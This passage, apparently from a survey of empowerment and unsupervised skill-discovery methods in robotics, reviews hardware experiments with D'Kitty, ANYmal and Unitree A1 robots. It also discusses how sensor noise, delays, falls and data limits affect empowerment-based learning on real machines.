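Here β sets how much variety matters. Gabriel's master's thesis, *Empowered Skills* (2017), explains that the task reward is necessary because in many tasks varied behavior need not be useful. Pole balancing is an exception, since the most empowered state happens to be the right one.

In the table-tennis experiment, a standard learning method always sent the ball to the same target, while the new method spread its shots over the table. Raising β increased the spread with little loss of reward, but at β = 1,000 the arm began hitting balls into the net. When the chosen outcome was the ball's speed instead, the speeds became more varied and the bounce points stayed closer together.

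Variety, measured here by the entropy H, includes differences that arise by chance, which empowerment excludes. Chance may add almost nothing in a predictable simulator, but on a real table an arm could also increase variety with strokes whose results it can't control, so the objective would need to subtract the variety due to chance.

### Twenty hours with D'Kitty

D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors, is the clearest case of a robot learning from an information-based reward on the hardware itself. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma and colleagues trained it with DADS, which rewards skills for moving the body in ways that are predictable and different from one another.

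The original DADS needed too much data to train a real robot, partly because it discarded the data after every update. The newer version keeps the latest 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes of movement, and recalculates their rewards whenever the prediction network changes. It also gives more weight to old actions that the current policy is likely to repeat. In simulations, these changes cut the data needed by up to a factor of four. The researchers chose the settings in simulation, but the real robots then learned by walking.

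Training took about 20 hours over three days, including repairs, in a walled area that was initially four meters square. It produced some 300,000 steps, or only about 8 hours of movement at ten steps per second.

The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour and spent the next few hours moving almost at random. After five or six hours it had a regular gait, though it could not yet control its direction well. By about 16 hours it could walk reliably in several directions, using two gaits.

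In 20 ten-second test runs with randomly chosen skills, D'Kitty traveled 2.2 meters on average and fell once. A planner could also combine the skills to walk the robot to a goal without further training. So a skill-based reward can produce locomotion on a real robot. The evidence here includes measured distances and falls as well as videos.

As with the simulated ant, the prediction network received only horizontal position, which pushed D'Kitty to travel. A trial also ended as soon as the robot tilted more than about 25 degrees, so staying upright let it collect more reward. The balance it developed in the first hour is therefore little evidence that empowerment alone would keep a robot upright.

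Keeping the experiment going took a lot of work:

- **Getting up.** A programmed routine for standing up was slow and did not always work. A person could do it faster, but the software sometimes started the next trial before the robot was ready.
- **Wear.** Random movements loosened screws and sometimes destroyed motors. Limiting the motors to about half their maximum drive signal prevented the motor failures.
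- **Cables.** Each robot trailed three cables, and the overhead support that kept them from tangling also pulled on the robot. The researchers think this encouraged simpler, more reliable movements and the use of more than one gait.
- **Space.** Two robots shared the area at first, but they risked colliding as they learned to walk, so one had to leave about two-fifths of the way through.

Lack of space eventually ended the experiment. At the speed D'Kitty reached in the tests, it would travel about 4.3 meters in a 20-second trial, farther than the original area allowed. The researchers enlarged the area and cut the trials from 20 seconds to 10, then 8, then 6. The shortest trials began to harm learning, so the researchers stopped the experiment, although the reward was still rising.

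With the same method, a three-fingered robot hand called D'Claw also learned to turn a valve in both directions. The experiment was done only in simulation, so it adds nothing to the hardware evidence.

### Skills carried over from simulation

Later teams mostly avoided these difficulties by training in simulation and running the finished policy on a robot. They still had to make sure the skills were safe for the hardware.

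METRA and a related method reward skills for going as far as possible, which produced nearly uniformly fast movement when Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, tried them on a simulated quadruped. Such speeds would be too aggressive for most real robots. Their alternative treats the length of the skill code as an instruction for how far to go. With an encoder φ and trials of N steps, the reward is

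r = 1 / (1 + σe), where e = ‖N(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²,

and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. In a trial of 300 steps, a code of length 50 asks for a change in φ of about 0.17 per step, and a code of length 5 asks for about 0.017. A robot that matches either one exactly earns the full reward of 1, so slow walking is worth as much as running. As a further constraint, φ may not change by more than the distance between the two states.

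The robot reaches a place by using the difference between the encoded goal and its encoded current state as its skill code. It recalculates the code at every step, so the code shrinks and the robot slows down as it nears the goal. A real ANYmal, a quadruped with 12 joints, reached two successive targets this way and stopped at each, without training on the goal-reaching task. In simulation, the faster baseline repeatedly overshot its target.

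The encoder received all the robot's readings and learned to concentrate on position without being set up to do so, apparently because position and velocity could change the most. In that respect the locomotion is more interesting than D'Kitty's, although the distance measure still depends on the units of the readings.

The agent also received ordinary rewards for saving energy, moving smoothly, keeping its body level and at a normal height, and avoiding unwanted contacts. Atanassov and colleagues report that the robot learned varied skills without these rewards, and that they were needed only for smoother, better-looking motion. But they also say that their distance constraint does not stop a skill meant to be slow from moving the robot fast, and that in practice the extra rewards discouraged this. The extra rewards may therefore have contributed more to the robot's controllability than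 they imply.

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) worked with a smaller quadruped, the Unitree A1. They first trained a single decoder on all the simulated robot's motion readings. This version's reward rose faster than any other's, but most of its 100 skills just held different poses without moving. Earlier skill learners had shown the same weakness in simulation.

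Three decoders replace the single one. One receives the body's velocity and rotation, one receives the direction of gravity, and one receives the joint states. The reward is the average of their scores. With 100 skills, a decoder that recognizes the skill perfectly scores ln 100, or 4.61 nats. If a skill is a still pose that only the joint decoder can recognize, and the other two assign equal probability to every skill, those two score zero and the reward is only 1.54 nats. To get a higher reward, the robot must also vary its movement or tilt between skills.

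The researchers then ran each skill for 20 simulated seconds and measured how much of the range of velocities and tilts the skills covered. Coverage was 22% with the single decoder on all readings, 50% with the best single-decoder version and 59% with three decoders. The measure left out joint positions, so it did not count the variety of poses that the first version had learned. This omission seems reasonable if the goal is locomotion, but it makes the comparison less neutral.

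Before moving the policy to a real A1, Cui and colleagues varied the simulated friction, masses, motor strength and delays, and gave the robot random pushes. They also penalized collisions, high torque and jerky movement. They report that the skills worked reliably on the real robot and show pictures of it, but their detailed evidence comes from the simulator, and they give no distances, fall rates or number of trials for the real robot.

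### Five hours on a real A1

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained an A1 quadruped directly on the hardware. Their method, URSA, collected five hours of experience and, like the drone's controller, learned from imagined movement in a world model. It used a task reward for moving forward stably, so it is not an empowerment method, but it shows that a real quadruped can learn a lot in that time.

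URSA defines a skill by the average of certain features while the robot moves. If the features record which feet touch the ground, a skill might keep the left feet down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which would look like a limp. In the main experiment, the features were two numbers that a network produced by compressing the robot's posture. The policy had to move the robot forward as well as it could while matching a requested pair of numbers.

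The method stores 4,096 examples of reachable features and keeps replacing those too similar to others with more distinctive ones. This spreads the requests across what the robot has already done, but the method does not reward the robot for discovering something new. The resulting gaits ranged from crawling with the body near the ground to more agile walking.

The researchers treated safety as a constraint. They defined a set of acceptable, upright states and used a network to predict whether a skill would take the robot outside it. If the network predicted this, training prioritized safety over speed and variety. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

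The variety of skills proved useful when the researchers disabled joints or whole legs. The robot tried different skills, used the results to choose the next one, and in one case recovered much of its performance within eight attempts. URSA did better than the baseline in three of five damage tests on the real robot. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only two training runs. It supports the practical case for having many skills, which is also part of the appeal of empowerment.

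The hardware trials differ in both their rewards and where the training took place:

| Source | Machine | Main reward | Training | Result on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker-Ehmck and colleagues | Self-built drone | Task | Learned model, from 30 minutes of real flight | Flew to a marker and hovered |
| *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* | D'Kitty | Skill-based | Real robot, about 20 hours | Walked in several directions |
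| Atanassov and colleagues | ANYmal | Skill-based, plus posture and smoothness terms | Simulation | Reached two targets and stopped |
| Cui and colleagues | Unitree A1 | Skill-based, plus penalties | Simulation | Performed varied movements |
| Grillotti and colleagues | Unitree A1 | Task, with a requested style of movement | Learned model, from 5 hours on the real robot | Walked in varied ways and adapted to damage |

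### What changes outside the simulator

The most obvious difference between simulators and real robots is the amount of data. SEE trained its simulated ant for 500 million steps. At D'Kitty's ten steps per second, the same number of steps would take about 19 months of continuous operation. Cui and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once, so each simulated second produced more than an hour of experience. A learned model can reduce the amount of real data needed, but it still needs examples of the situations that matter, which for an empowerment agent include walls, falls and objects it has not yet learned to use.

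Sensor noise is a more specific problem for empowerment agents because it changes the reward itself. If a drone's commands typically shift it by 10 centimeters, increasing the sensor error from 1 centimeter to 5 lowers its empowerment from 2.31 nats to 0.80, even though the drone moves exactly as before. A poor sensor may make a task reward for reaching a marker harder to measure, but it does not change how that reward is defined.

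If the error is the same everywhere, places may still rank in the same order by empowerment. But D'Kitty's tracking system became noisier near the edges of its area. In the drone example, moving from a place with the smaller error to one with the larger error would lower empowerment by 1.5 nats, more than twice the drop at a wall for the ball on a line. An empowerment agent might then avoid the edges mainly because the cameras track it poorly there. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a preference for open space.

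Empowerment estimates must also account for delays. The drone took one 72-millisecond step to compute each command, so a command could not affect the next sensor reading, and comparing the two would show no influence. Estimates have to start from when the command takes effect and allow for any further delay in the sensors.

Falls are expensive on real robots, and every team used something other than the information reward to prevent them. D'Kitty's trials ended when it tilted too far, the ANYmal earned rewards for keeping its body level, the two A1 projects used penalties or a safety constraint, and the drone had its flight controller. These precautions were sensible, but because of them, none of the trials tested the prediction that an empowerment agent will stay upright.

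Ending a trial at a fall also removes the data needed to test the prediction, because it leaves no record of what the agent could have done from the ground. In simulation, Li's quadruped could still do many things on its back, so it isn't safe to assume that a fallen robot has almost no empowerment. Testing this on a real robot would mean letting it keep moving after a fall, at some risk to its motors.

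A physical robot also cannot try several skills from exact copies of the same state, which SEE could do in the survival game. D'Kitty would have to walk back, and its joints, cables and position would then be slightly different. The agent must instead combine experience from similar states, and it can mistake small differences between them for effects of its actions.

A learned model can get around this because it can predict any number of futures from one recorded state. But its predictions get worse with each step, so those for the drone covered at most ten steps, or 0.7 seconds. That may be long enough to learn that a drone has more control away from a wall, but it is too short to learn that flying through a doorway would give it more room a minute later.
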